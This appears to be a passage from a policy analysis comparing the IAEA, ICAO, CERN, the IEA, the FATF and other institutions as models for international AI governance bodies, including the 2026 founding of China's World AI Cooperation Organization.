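IAEA inspectors at first concentrated on the nuclear material that governments declared. This wasn't enough in Iraq, where they had regularly visited declared sites but discovered after the 1991 Gulf War that the country had a secret weapons programme, part of it at the same complex where they had been working. In 1997 the Agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement under which a country reports more of its nuclear industry and opens more places to inspectors at short notice. According to NTI's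 *Treaty Verification*, inspectors now check declarations, compare buildings with the designs they were given, and can ask for a special inspection if a country's information is inadequate.

Each country has to accept the IAEA's Additional Protocol separately. In 2024, 31 states with a comprehensive safeguards agreement still had no Additional Protocol in force, so the IAEA could conclude only that their declared nuclear material remained in peaceful use (Energy Jobline, 2025).

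The IAEA's role has changed since it was founded in 1957, so anyone who wants to copy it should say which period they mean. An AI agency modelled on the IAEA of 1957 would distribute computing power and check on the countries that received it. One modelled on the IAEA of the 1970s would count what governments declared. Most people who propose an "IAEA for AI" seem to want the agency of 1997, which can also look for what governments left out. The IAEA gained that role forty years after its founding, following the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its own failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme.

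Supporters of copying can reply that the IAEA's form survived all this, so founders don't have to get the functions right at the start. They are partly right, because the clause that let the Agency inspect on request was broad enough to cover a task its founders had not planned in detail. But the original purpose remained, and members still argue over it. In February 2026 the G-77 (2026), a large group of developing countries, asked for a budget that reflects the "equal importance" of the Agency's three statutory tasks, one of which is promoting nuclear technology. Iran's mission complained that inspection takes up most of the regular budget.

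### What the IAEA costs

*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) suggests that Iran's figure is too high, though the complaint has some basis. Verification makes up just over half of the total if general administration is excluded.

| Programme | 2026 operating budget | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear verification | €171.4m | 39% |
| Policy, management and administration | €94.6m | 22% |
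| Nuclear techniques for development and the environment | €48.5m | 11% |
| Nuclear power, fuel cycle and science | €47.7m | 11% |
| Nuclear safety and security | €42.8m | 10% |
| Management of technical cooperation | €31.1m | 7% |

The table leaves out a technical cooperation programme of €129.1 million, which pays for projects in member states. The Agency has 180 members and roughly 2,500 staff. The IAEA says it applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, with more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites. Nuclear Engineering International reported that inspectors spent over 14,000 days on site in 2023. If each inspector spent 100 days a year on site, that would take 140 inspectors, plus the people who analyse samples, satellite images and declarations.

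The IAEA's verification work alone costs about fifteen times as much as the £9.8 million testing body in the earlier example. A finance minister who hears a proposal for "an IAEA for AI" may refuse to fund it, even if the speaker only wants a body with 35 staff.

The Agency is short of money despite its reputation. Members froze the 2026 budget in cash terms, which cut the planned total by 3.8 per cent, and the draft for 2027 repeats the freeze, according to the G-77. In June 2026 the head of the Agency warned that it could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half of the members, including some of the largest contributors, had not paid their dues, according to the European Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026).

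The IAEA's regular budget covers inspections, but its safeguards department increasingly relies on donations to develop new methods, for example for small reactors or reactors on ships. *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (IAEA, 2026) lists the department's requests. This arrangement would be a bigger problem for an AI body, because its staff would have to replace their methods every few months.

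### Uranium and AI compared

| Feature | Nuclear material | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors count | Kilograms of uranium and plutonium | Chips and computing time; no agreed unit for dangerous ability |
| Visibility | Radioactive, and leaves traces on surfaces | Large data centres are visible; a copied model is a set of files |
| Owners | Governments, or companies that they license closely | Mostly private companies in two countries |
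| Speed of change | Reactors run for decades | New models every few months |
| What states gain by joining | Technology, training, and some assurance about their neighbours | Test results and warnings, and perhaps access to models |
| Who can enforce | The UN Security Council and individual states | Host governments, and importing states within their own markets |

Nuclear inspectors use a "significant quantity", the rough amount of material from which a country could make a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, that is the amount containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Inspectors aim to detect the loss of that much within one month, according to the IAEA (2025). The figure has lasted for decades because the physics of a bomb doesn't change. An equivalent threshold for AI, measured in computing power, would keep falling because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less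 computing.

Inventory records can reveal when uranium has been removed from a store, but they can't reveal when someone has copied a model's weights, because the originals stay in place. Chips are more like uranium because nobody can copy them and few companies make them, so many researchers want to control chips instead of software. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports limits to this comparison. Chips aren't radioactive, so hidden ones are harder to detect, and once a developer has released a model's weights, it is too late to control the chips that trained it.

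The two bargains also place the burden of inspection on different countries. Under the NPT, the leading powers kept their weapons, and the other members accepted inspection in return for technology and a promise of disarmament. In AI, most countries have no frontier developer to inspect, so they would gain information and give up almost nothing. The United States and China would bear nearly all the intrusion, and they already know the most about their own companies' models. They would join only if each badly wanted to see inside the other's laboratories. Nabil adds that rival powers broadly agree that the spread of nuclear weapons is dangerous but have no such agreement on the long-term risks of AI.

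Enforcement is hard even for uranium, because the IAEA can report a violation but can't punish it. In June 2026 Iran was still barring inspectors from every site except the Bushehr power plant, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), so the Agency couldn't reach a conclusion about material that included 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Most of that was enriched to 60 per cent, which makes it about ten significant quantities. According to the IAEA (2026), Iran had replied in February that attacks on the country and continuing threats made normal inspections legally untenable. The Agency's board passed another resolution calling on Iran to comply.

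The inspectors knew how much uranium to look for when they returned because they had measured it before they lost access. But an AI laboratory that shut inspectors out for a year could have trained and copied several new models, and inspectors would learn little about them from the old records. If the board of an AI agency then complained to the Security Council about an American or Chinese company, that company's government could veto any action.

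### What researchers make of the analogy

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover early attempts to control nuclear technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. The works on institutions often mention the IAEA, usually with a warning. They cite its trouble with enforcement, the difficulty of monitoring software, the speed of AI development, the role of private companies, and the lack of a shared shock like Hiroshima. Many conclude that founders shouldn't copy any single organisation whole.

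Her own conclusion is more favourable to the analogy. She finds that researchers use nuclear history to describe rivalry precisely, to learn what fails, and to make bold ideas respectable enough to discuss. One failure was the American Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as a way to lock in the American lead. Beijing would probably object on similar grounds if a Western negotiator proposed freezing frontier AI at today's level.

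This is a persuasive defence of studying the IAEA, but founders can't use it to decide whether to copy the agency. Hatz included only works that engaged with a nuclear case and made recommendations for AI, so a researcher who found the comparison useless and wrote about something else would not appear among the 43. The review therefore shows how people use the analogy, but not how often it misleads them.

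*Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) examines how the IAEA and the OPCW responded when countries broke the rules or were accused of doing so. After whistleblowers revealed Iran's secret nuclear programme, IAEA inspectors gathered evidence that led to sanctions and eventually to a deal, which the United States left in 2018. The OPCW, which has a similar structure, suspended Syria's privileges in 2021 over chemical weapons, but Syria's ally Russia blocked tougher measures in the Security Council. When the United States accused Russia of using chemical weapons in Ukraine, the OPCW opened no official investigation.

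Wasil still thinks the inspectors are worth having, because governments need evidence they can trust. He expects compliance to be intermittent, and would use an AI agreement to gain time for safety research, not to hold the technology back permanently. If he is right, the IAEA's slow growth makes it a seriously flawed model, because an agreement that lasts ten years is of little use if its inspectorate needs forty to mature.

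Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that an AI counterpart to the IAEA was unlikely because verification is "practically impossible". He was discussing a comprehensive ban, which would require checking an enormous number of users. A limit on the largest training runs would involve far fewer sites, and engineers are already testing ways to verify such a limit.

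### The IPCC, CERN and civil aviation

Governments set up the IPCC in 1988 to assess research on climate change. Scientists review the published studies, and governments approve the summary line by line, which makes it awkward for them to reject the findings later. A full round of reports takes five to seven years, which would be too slow for AI because the reports would describe models that nobody uses any more. Climate scientists also publish most of their measurements, whereas AI companies keep many test results to themselves. The UN's scientific panel on AI has borrowed the useful part of the IPCC model, assessment by independent experts, and left out government approval.

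CERN's founders wanted to build particle accelerators that no European country could afford alone. The leading AI companies can already afford their machines, and they employ many of the researchers a joint laboratory would need. Some supporters of a "CERN for AI" have a different purpose. Ian Hogarth, who later chaired Britain's AI Safety Institute, proposed an "island", a secure international laboratory for research on superintelligence. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has backed a similar idea. Wasil points out that the plan works only if governments ban such research everywhere else and can detect violations. The island's founders would therefore need an inspectorate as well as a laboratory, whereas CERN's founders never had to stop anyone from building a rival accelerator. They would also have to replace CERN's openness with secrecy.

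The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) grew out of a 1944 conference in Chicago, where more than 50 countries met to discuss civil aviation. The United States wanted open competition between airlines, while Britain wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares. The countries never fully settled this disagreement, and left landing rights to deals between pairs of countries. Meanwhile, specialists in the subcommittees agreed on weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences. ICAO now maintains 19 technical annexes, and national regulators enforce them.

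Regroup Playbook suggests dividing AI governance in the same way, with common safety standards in one forum and disputes over export controls and computing power in smaller groups. This is probably the best idea to take from the three organisations, because governments could agree on test methods while still arguing about chips. The division would be less clear than in aviation, however, because a register of chips would help inspectors verify a safety agreement and also help a government enforce its export controls.

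Two other features of ICAO's system would not transfer to AI. A country can turn away an aircraft that doesn't meet ICAO's standards, but users can download an open model without anyone's permission. ICAO also relies on national aviation authorities to apply its rules, and most countries have no equivalent authority for AI.

### What founders gain and risk by copying

| | Gain | Risk |
|---|---|---|
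| Negotiating speed | Talks start from a complete draft | Members reopen old disputes, such as promotion against inspection |
| Tested legal text | Clauses on dues, voting and immunities work from the first day | Inspection clauses written for governments and uranium miss companies and model weights |
| Public understanding | Voters and ministers picture inspectors at once | They expect a power to shut laboratories that the IAEA never had |
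| Legitimacy | A familiar form with nearly every country inside | Resentment of a system with one rule for the leading powers and another for the rest |
| Fit | Good for declarations and counting chips | Poor for testing models or sending a warning within hours |
| Room to change | A broad founding treaty can take on new tasks | New powers may need each member's separate consent |

Copying an existing organisation helps mostly during the negotiations, while most of the risks appear after the body opens and its staff have to work with what the negotiators chose. Copying may also save less time than it appears to. The negotiators who created the OPCW could study the IAEA throughout, but they still needed more than a decade to agree on the Chemical Weapons Convention. They spent much of that time on what inspectors could see and whom they could inspect without warning, questions they could not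 settle by copying an existing statute.

Drafters can still easily copy clauses on immunities or dues, but they have to write their own definition of what inspectors may examine, and the body's value depends on that definition.

### The reply that advocates mean only inspection

Advocates fairly answer much of this criticism by saying that they use "IAEA" as shorthand for one function, independent inspection, and are not asking for uranium banks or radiotherapy projects. Their proposals also stop short of copying the whole agency. OpenAI's leaders wrote of "something like" an IAEA and listed its tasks, Guterres spoke of the agency as an inspiration, and Accascina would start with a single unit.

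The answer works better for Accascina than for the others. OpenAI's list includes control over deployment, and Wasil found that proposals for an "IAEA for AI" generally also cover setting standards and distributing the benefits of AI. A body with all those jobs would both promote AI and police it, the same mixture of roles that IAEA members still argue about. Advocates who want only inspection could avoid the confusion by saying "inspectors" and specifying what they should inspect.

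Inspection is also harder to detach than it sounds. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, went through 24 tools that the Agency uses and looked for an AI counterpart to each. She takes no position on whether the world needs an AI agency. Three of her examples show how much the tools differ:

- The Agency's open-source information system collects news, scientific papers and company announcements twice a day, and analysts check the entries. Krawec rates an AI version as highly feasible, because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission.
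- Under the voluntary reporting scheme, governments send more information than they have to, such as extra trade data. She gives an AI version a medium rating, since companies already publish some safety information but could stop.
- A physical inventory listing is an itemised account of all the nuclear material at a site. An AI version would list the chips and other hardware in a data centre. She rates it low, because it needs a central authority that can demand the list and keep it confidential.

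The IAEA tools that are easiest to copy are those that depend least on uranium or legal powers. But Krawec also argues that the IAEA works because its analysts compare information from different sources. A news report about a new data centre is more useful when analysts can check it against a government's declaration and an inspector's visit. Copying only the news database would provide a helpful research tool, but not the cross-checks that make the IAEA's conclusions credible.

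### A rule for borrowing single parts

Founders can borrow a part from an existing organisation if it serves a function on their list and everything it relied on there exists for AI or can be built. Most bad choices are parts that relied on something that doesn't exist for AI and can't be built.

| Part | What it relies on | Use for AI |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA's open-source database | Public information and a few analysts | Copy now |
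| IAEA's inventory lists | A legal duty to report, and items that nobody can copy | Later, for chips but not for weights |
| Aviation's protection for people who report honest mistakes | Courts and regulators that respect it | Copy where national law allows |
| ICAO's enforcement by national regulators | A competent regulator in each country | Only for countries that have one |
| IPCC's line-by-line approval | Evidence that stays current for years | Leave out |
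| CERN's duty to publish | Results that are safe to share | Leave out for dangerous capabilities |

The drafters should write the assumptions behind each borrowed clause next to it and set a date for members to check whether they still hold. Inventory lists, for example, are worth keeping only while dangerous models need large numbers of chips.

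## Whether founders start from functions in practice

Founders need to know what the new body has to do before they can judge which parts to borrow. Ramos, writing in IPS Journal, believes governments worked in this order when they created the International Energy Agency (IEA), the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) and the OECD's Inclusive Framework on tax. She says she saw this first-hand at the OECD, although she was there only for the last of the three. The dates of the main decisions support her on legal form, which was settled late in each case. They support her much less on staff, because in all three cases the founders could rely on existing staff of the OECD or national ministries.

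### What political scientists expect

Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, argued that states shape an institution to suit the problem they face. They tried to explain five features of institutions: who can join, how many issues the institution covers, how much work a central body does, how members control the institution, and how easily they can adjust its rules. Their explanations were based on features of the problem, such as how strongly states are tempted to cheat, how many states there are, and how much they don't know. For example, states should give more work to a central body when they can't observe one another's behaviour, and should keep the rules flexible when they can't predict how the world will change. Both conditions hold for frontier AI, so under the theory, an AI institution should have central inspectors and rules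 that members can revise quickly.

This theory is about fit and doesn't strictly predict an order. States could pick a form first and still end up with one that suits the problem. But if the problem explains the form, negotiators should roughly agree on the problem early, then refer back to it when they argue about votes and staff.

Other scholars expect founders to copy existing organisations. In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell (1983) argued that organisations in the same field become alike partly through imitation, which they expected to be most common where goals are ambiguous and people understand the technology poorly. If founders of AI bodies behave this way, we should expect them to choose a form before anyone has defined the task, and bodies with quite different problems to look similar.

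Staff of existing international organisations often help to design new ones. In *Organizational Progeny*, Tana Johnson (2014) argued that they use the opportunity to make the new body harder for governments to control. If she is right, a host and some officials should be in place before founders choose the legal form, and those officials should be among the drafters.

These explanations are hard to tell apart because copying can be a rational way to save time. Alexander Wendt (2001), writing in the same journal issue as Koremenos and her colleagues, objected that states may also choose a form because it seems legitimate, and that nobody can show a design was rational without testing such alternatives. One practical test is to look for clauses that depart from the host's usual practice. Founders who borrowed a committee's offices but rewrote its voting rule to suit the new task were designing,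 while those who kept a rule that makes the task harder were probably copying, or at least settling for what was available.

### The International Energy Agency, 1974

In October 1973, Arab oil producers cut supplies and embargoed several countries, including the United States and the Netherlands. The OECD already had an emergency oil-sharing scheme for its European members, but it required unanimity and the members didn't use it. In February 1974, thirteen governments met in Washington to discuss saving energy, sharing oil and developing alternatives. They set up a coordinating group of senior officials, which was to assign tasks to existing organisations where they could do them and form temporary working parties for the rest.

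The officials spent the next months on the oil-sharing system. Each country would hold emergency stocks, at first equal to 60 days of net imports. If the group lost at least 7 per cent of its normal supply, the members would cut consumption and share the remaining oil. That year they also agreed to place the work inside the OECD, which had energy specialists and a building in Paris. The OECD's Council created the agency on 15 November 1974, with France, Finland and Greece abstaining, and 16 countries signed the treaty three days later. The agency's first executive director, Ulf Lantzke, was already the OECD Secretary-General's adviser on energy.

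The founders therefore settled the task first, then the host, and then the legal form, all within nine months. They also changed the part of the OECD's procedure that had failed. The agency's staff decide whether a shortage is large enough to trigger emergency measures, which then go ahead unless the member states vote by a special majority to stop them. Votes depend partly on how much oil each country consumes. OECD members normally decide by agreement, so these rules are good evidence that the founders designed the agency deliberately. An AI incident desk could use a similar rule for its warnings.

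The founders also kept the OECD rule that only OECD members can join, which has served the agency less well. The rule caused few problems in 1974, when most of the big oil importers were in the OECD or eligible for it. China has since become the world's largest importer of crude oil, but it can only be an associate. For an AI body, a host's membership rule would matter from the first day, because China, one of the two leading countries in AI, is outside the OECD.

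In the agency's first fifty years, its members never activated the sharing system that the founders had defined so carefully, even when Sweden asked for it in 1979 as the Iranian revolution disrupted supplies. The agency proved useful in other ways, by coordinating releases from emergency stocks (first in 1991) and by publishing energy data that governments and companies rely on. Starting from a task helped the founders open the agency quickly with a clear purpose, but they guessed wrong about which part of its work would matter most.

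### The Financial Action Task Force, 1989

The G7 leaders created the FATF in one paragraph of the declaration from their Paris summit in July 1989. They asked it to assess existing cooperation against money laundering, consider further measures and report by April 1990. France would call the first meeting. The paragraph did not provide for a treaty, a budget or a permanent secretariat.

Fifteen countries and the European Commission took part in the first year of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). More than 130 experts from finance ministries, police forces and bank supervisors worked in three groups, and the task force published forty recommendations in 1990. The members did not have to decide whether they wanted a lasting body until then. They chose to continue, and a small secretariat began work at the OECD in the early 1990s, although the FATF has never been part of it. The FATF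 still has no founding treaty, and its members renewed its mandate for fixed periods until 2019, when ministers made it open-ended.

Of the three bodies, this one fits Ramos's description best, although its experts could combine two existing texts and fill the gaps. A UN convention of December 1988 already required governments to make laundering drug money a crime, and the Basel Committee had published principles for banks the same month. The members later examined one another's laws through peer reviews like those the OECD uses in other fields.

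A task force on frontier AI would lack the FATF's reach without the United States and China. The G7 countries and their partners contained most of the world's large financial centres, so they could put much of the FATF's report into effect at home. An AI task force could still follow the FATF in setting a nine-month deadline, which was easy to agree on. For example, six governments could ask their testing institutes for a common incident form by next summer without settling anything else.

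A body can do its defined task well for decades and still have little effect on the harm that prompted it. Whether the FATF succeeded, for example, depends on the measure. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards, even though it has no treaty. But the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized or froze less than 1 per cent of the criminal money that passes through the financial system.

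### The Inclusive Framework on tax, 2016

In February 2013 OECD staff published a report on how multinational companies shift profits to places where they pay little tax. A plan with 15 actions followed in July, and the G20 backed it. The measures were then negotiated by 44 countries (OECD and G20 members and two candidates for OECD membership), which finished in October 2015. In February 2016 G20 finance ministers endorsed the Inclusive Framework, which opened the work to other countries. More than 80 countries and territories were involved by its first meeting, in Kyoto that summer.

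The task came before the institution here, since the future members already had a finished set of rules to put into practice. The host and staff were in place even earlier. The OECD's tax committee became the framework's decision-making body, with the newcomers taking part on an equal footing, and the OECD's tax officials became its secretariat. Nobody drafted a treaty to found the framework. Johnson's account fits this case better than the others, because officials in an existing organisation first described the problem and then served the body that dealt with it.

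Countries that joined in 2016 accepted four minimum standards that they had not helped to write. Many developing countries resented this, and in 2023 the UN General Assembly voted to start work on a separate UN tax convention, an African initiative. So a body can start from its functions and still face opposition if a small group chose them. Countries could easily make the same complaint about an AI body if the ten founding members of the institutes' network chose its tasks.

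### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's government proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 26 July 2025. According to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025), the proposal already included the name and a provisional headquarters in Shanghai. In Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*, the Chinese foreign ministry official Ma Zhaoxu named a first task, drafting technical and ethical guidelines, and said that any willing government could join. These announcements do not show that China chose the form before the functions, because the name, the headquarters, a broad purpose and a first task appeared at almost the same time. The details of the charter stayed undisclosed.

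By June 2026 China was speeding up the preparations, which CGTN (2026) presented as an answer to calls from the Global South to close the digital divide. Kazakhstan then published a draft of the agreement for public comment. According to Elgeldina's *Kazakhstan May Become Founding Member of New International AI Organization*, the draft covers AI governance, standardisation and safe development, for civilian purposes only. The ministry that prepared it expected no negative social, economic or legal consequences for Kazakhstan. The obligations are probably light, since a government would be unlikely to write that about a treaty that let foreign inspectors into its companies. The comment period ran until 15 July and Kazakhstan signed the next day, which left no time to revise the draft in response to comments.

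#### What the agreement fixes

Twenty-nine countries signed in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, ten days short of a year after the proposal. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the founders included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. None had formally announced its membership before the signing. Other governments may still have helped China draft the text, since governments often negotiate privately.

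According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026), the signatories agreed that WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai, that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It aims to promote cooperation and governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications (RCC), a group of communications authorities from former Soviet countries, is more specific about the work. It lists three main functions: harmonising technical standards, making AI products work together, and supporting open-source software.

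These are subjects rather than functions. "Harmonising technical standards" could mean publishing a yearly comparison of national rules, which needs a few analysts, or running a laboratory that certifies products, which needs engineers and equipment. Neither summary gives the organisation's organs, voting rules, budget or number of staff, and nor does Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The treaty may well cover all four, because it is hard to create an organisation without saying who decides and who pays. But the governments chose to announce the seat and the legal status, and a finance ministry couldn't work out a headcount from those.

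#### What has happened since

Eight more countries signed the agreement on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). China's legislature approved it on 6 November, Beijing Daily (2026) reported. Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that WAICO had 38 founding members and that China was the first to ratify. He also said that China would keep working to bring the organisation into operation, according to Yicai (2026). So in November WAICO had a signed agreement and founding members but was not yet operating.

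Russia's government has also accepted the agreement and told its foreign ministry to notify China, according to the news agency Tatar-inform. This suggests that China keeps the official record of who has joined, as a treaty's host often does. Before the signing, Kazinform's summary of the draft referred to as many as 50 participating states, but only 38 had signed by November.

Kazakhstan had offered to hold the first meeting in Astana and to host a regional office for Central Asia, according to *Why Kazakhstan’s WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (Kemelova, 2026). Its minister for AI, Zhaslan Madiyev, spoke of countries competing for talent, computing power and a part in writing the rules. Those are understandable reasons to want an office, but before choosing a city, a designer would want to know what the office's staff would do.

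The stated emphasis has also changed. In July 2025 the first task was to draft guidelines. In July 2026 the RCC named standards and open-source software. By November Guo was stressing practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South. These could all be parts of one plan, with each speaker choosing the part that suited the audience. Or the tasks may still be undecided, more than a year after the founders chose a name and a city. A published work programme with staff posts assigned to its tasks would settle the question.

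#### How supporters and critics read it

Supporters mostly defend WAICO by pointing to who is missing from other bodies. Economic Daily's *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026) argues that governance is fragmented and lags behind the technology, with developing countries badly underrepresented, and takes China's ratification within four months as proof of its commitment. António Guterres, who attended the launch, called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi Jinping proposed in 2023 and said every nation needs a seat at the table, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, thought it could become a leading institution in the field.

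There is a fair argument against judging WAICO by its list of tasks. If the problem is that most countries have no place in the main initiatives, a treaty organisation that any government can join is part of the remedy, and choosing that form early makes sense. This is consistent with the work of Koremenos and her colleagues, who expected states to widen membership when they disagree strongly over who gains. But the UN's Global Dialogue already offers every country a seat, so WAICO has to give its members something more. Other bodies also already do much of the work it has announced, including the ITU and other standards bodies on standards and the UN's capacity-building network on training.

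China's money could supply the extra part. At the opening of the Shanghai conference, Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, AI cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union and ASEAN, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). The training is close to a proper function because its output can be counted: 1,000 places a year, or seven or eight for each of about 130 developing countries. But Xi made these promises on behalf of China, and if Chinese ministries run the programmes, WAICO's staff may have little to do with them.

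The same facts also allow a critical reading. China Economic Review, relaying the Chinese business magazine Caixin, describes WAICO as a push to shape global technology governance outside the UN system. The agreement refers to the UN Charter, but a body can respect the Charter and still answer only to its own members. Critics can add that China proposed the organisation, hosts it and was the first to ratify. WAICO could still be useful, as the United States had similar influence over the IEA, whose founding conference took place in Washington. But China's influence makes WAICO's voting rules and funding sources more important than its aims, because they determine how far other members could steer it away from Chinese priorities.

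The legal scholar Jianyun Huang supports a much stronger organisation than the one in the official summaries. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), he compares four institutional models: a treaty body like the IAEA, technical agencies such as ICAO and the ITU, non-governmental groups, and joint projects like CERN. He prefers a treaty body that borrows from the other three. It would harmonise safety standards, monitor compliance, share technology through a fund and a pool of computing power, and run a facility for evaluating frontier models. An advisory council would give equal votes to affected communities, developers and governments.

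Huang starts with harms and tasks, including incident reporting, before he turns to models, rather than simply starting from an organisation he admires. But he published his case eight days after the signing, and several of the tasks he uses to justify a treaty, above all monitoring and evaluation, don't appear in the summaries of what the states signed. His article strongly supports a WAICO with those tasks, but only weakly supports one that harmonises standards and promotes open-source software.

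His most useful suggestion is a framework convention, a general treaty that states sign first, followed by protocols that add specific duties as agreement grows. This gives founders a reason to settle the form before the functions, and the approach has worked before. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer required little more than research and cooperation, and the 1987 Montreal Protocol added limits on the chemicals that damage it. But the negotiators knew which chemicals they were worried about, and few companies made them. The 1992 climate convention followed the same plan for a far larger problem, and its members have struggled over binding limits ever since. AI seems closer to the climate case, unless the protocols stick to narrow subjects such as reporting a break-in.

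Huang also borrows a rule from civil aviation, where a state that doesn't follow an ICAO standard has to notify the organisation of the difference. He credits this openness with much of states' compliance. WAICO could adopt the rule without inspectors. A few staff could keep a public table of which countries follow which standard, and a small ministry buying a foreign AI system would have a reason to consult it.

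### The order of decisions compared

The UN's scientific panel and the network of AI safety institutes are newer than the OECD cases, but they help show whether founders settle functions, staffing or the institutional model first. In September 2024 the General Assembly decided to create the panel, and on 26 August 2025 it adopted the panel's detailed terms in resolution 79/325. The first national institutes in the network were hiring testers before governments agreed to link the institutes.

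| Body | Task | Host | Staff | Legal form | Main things borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | February to autumn 1974: share oil in an emergency | OECD, formally in November 1974 | From November 1974, partly from the OECD | OECD decision and treaty, November 1974 | Offices, energy specialists and membership rule |
| FATF | July 1989: report on money laundering by April 1990 | France at first, later a secretariat at the OECD | National experts in 1989, small secretariat in the early 1990s | No treaty; open-ended mandate in 2019 | UN definition of the crime, Basel principles, peer review |
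| Inclusive Framework | 2013 to 2015: rules against profit shifting | OECD throughout | OECD tax officials already in post | No treaty; G20 endorsement in February 2016 | Committee, staff and procedures |
| WAICO | Broad aims and a first job in July 2025; three subjects in July 2026 | Shanghai, provisional in July 2025 and agreed in July 2026 | None announced by November 2026 | Treaty signed in July 2026 | Form of a treaty organisation |
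| UN scientific panel | September 2024, with details in August 2025 | UN, from the start | UN officials, within existing resources | General Assembly resolution, August 2025 | Expert assessment, without government approval of the text |
| Network of AI safety institutes | May 2024, refocused in December 2025 | National institutes | National testers, from 2023 | No treaty; launched in November 2024 | The institutes' staff and software |

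In the three OECD cases, the founders defined a task before they settled the permanent legal form, and two of those bodies never got a treaty. This supports functions-first design. The table gives much less support to the idea that founders define the work and then look for staff, because the tax officials and national testers were already there and influenced what the new bodies would do. The FATF's founders used experts from their own ministries, so they could put off deciding on a secretariat until they had seen a result.

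WAICO differs from the others mainly in having no parent organisation. Nothing published so far suggests that an existing international secretariat will supply its staff, so it may have to recruit from scratch or depend on officials lent by China. Recruiting from scratch is slow, as the EU AI Office found, and depending on Chinese officials would strengthen the critics' argument. The staffing plan will therefore be a better guide to WAICO than the number of countries that sign.

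### How much these cases can prove

Three successful bodies are a small sample, and Ramos chose them to support an argument. All three have close ties to the OECD, so nobody can tell from them whether a clear task or a rich and experienced host explains their success. They also dealt with subjects that finance and energy ministries already understood, such as oil, which officials in 1974 could count in barrels. Officials in 2026 still disagree about what an AI test measures.

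The sample also leaves out bodies that failed, such as the International Trade Organization, which never came into being even though its founders had set out its functions in detail. In 1948 more than 50 countries signed a charter in Havana that covered tariffs, employment, commodity agreements, investment and the behaviour of large companies. The US Congress never approved it, and by the end of 1950 the American government had stopped seeking approval. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a narrower deal from 1947, survived. Governments applied it provisionally for almost half a century, with staff borrowed from the commission that was supposed to prepare the larger organisation.

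Some successful institutions also began with a form. When China proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2013, it had chosen the kind of institution before anyone had a list of projects. The drafters relied heavily on the charters of older development banks, and the bank opened in January 2016. It helped that the form largely determines the work, since a development bank lends money and the staff needed for lending are well known. Starting from the form is riskier for WAICO because being an "AI cooperation organisation" determines almost nothing about its work or staffing.

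The dates are imperfect evidence because they record when governments announced a decision, and officials may have agreed privately on an OECD home or a Shanghai headquarters months earlier. They also can't show whether the IEA would have opened later or worked worse if its founders had settled its legal form first in 1974. A better test would be to collect proposals for international bodies before their outcomes are known, record the order in which negotiators settle the task, the staff and the form, and then see which bodies open and do what they were meant to do. The 49 AI proposals that Maas and Villalobos reviewed would be a reasonable place to start, since most have not yet succeeded or failed.
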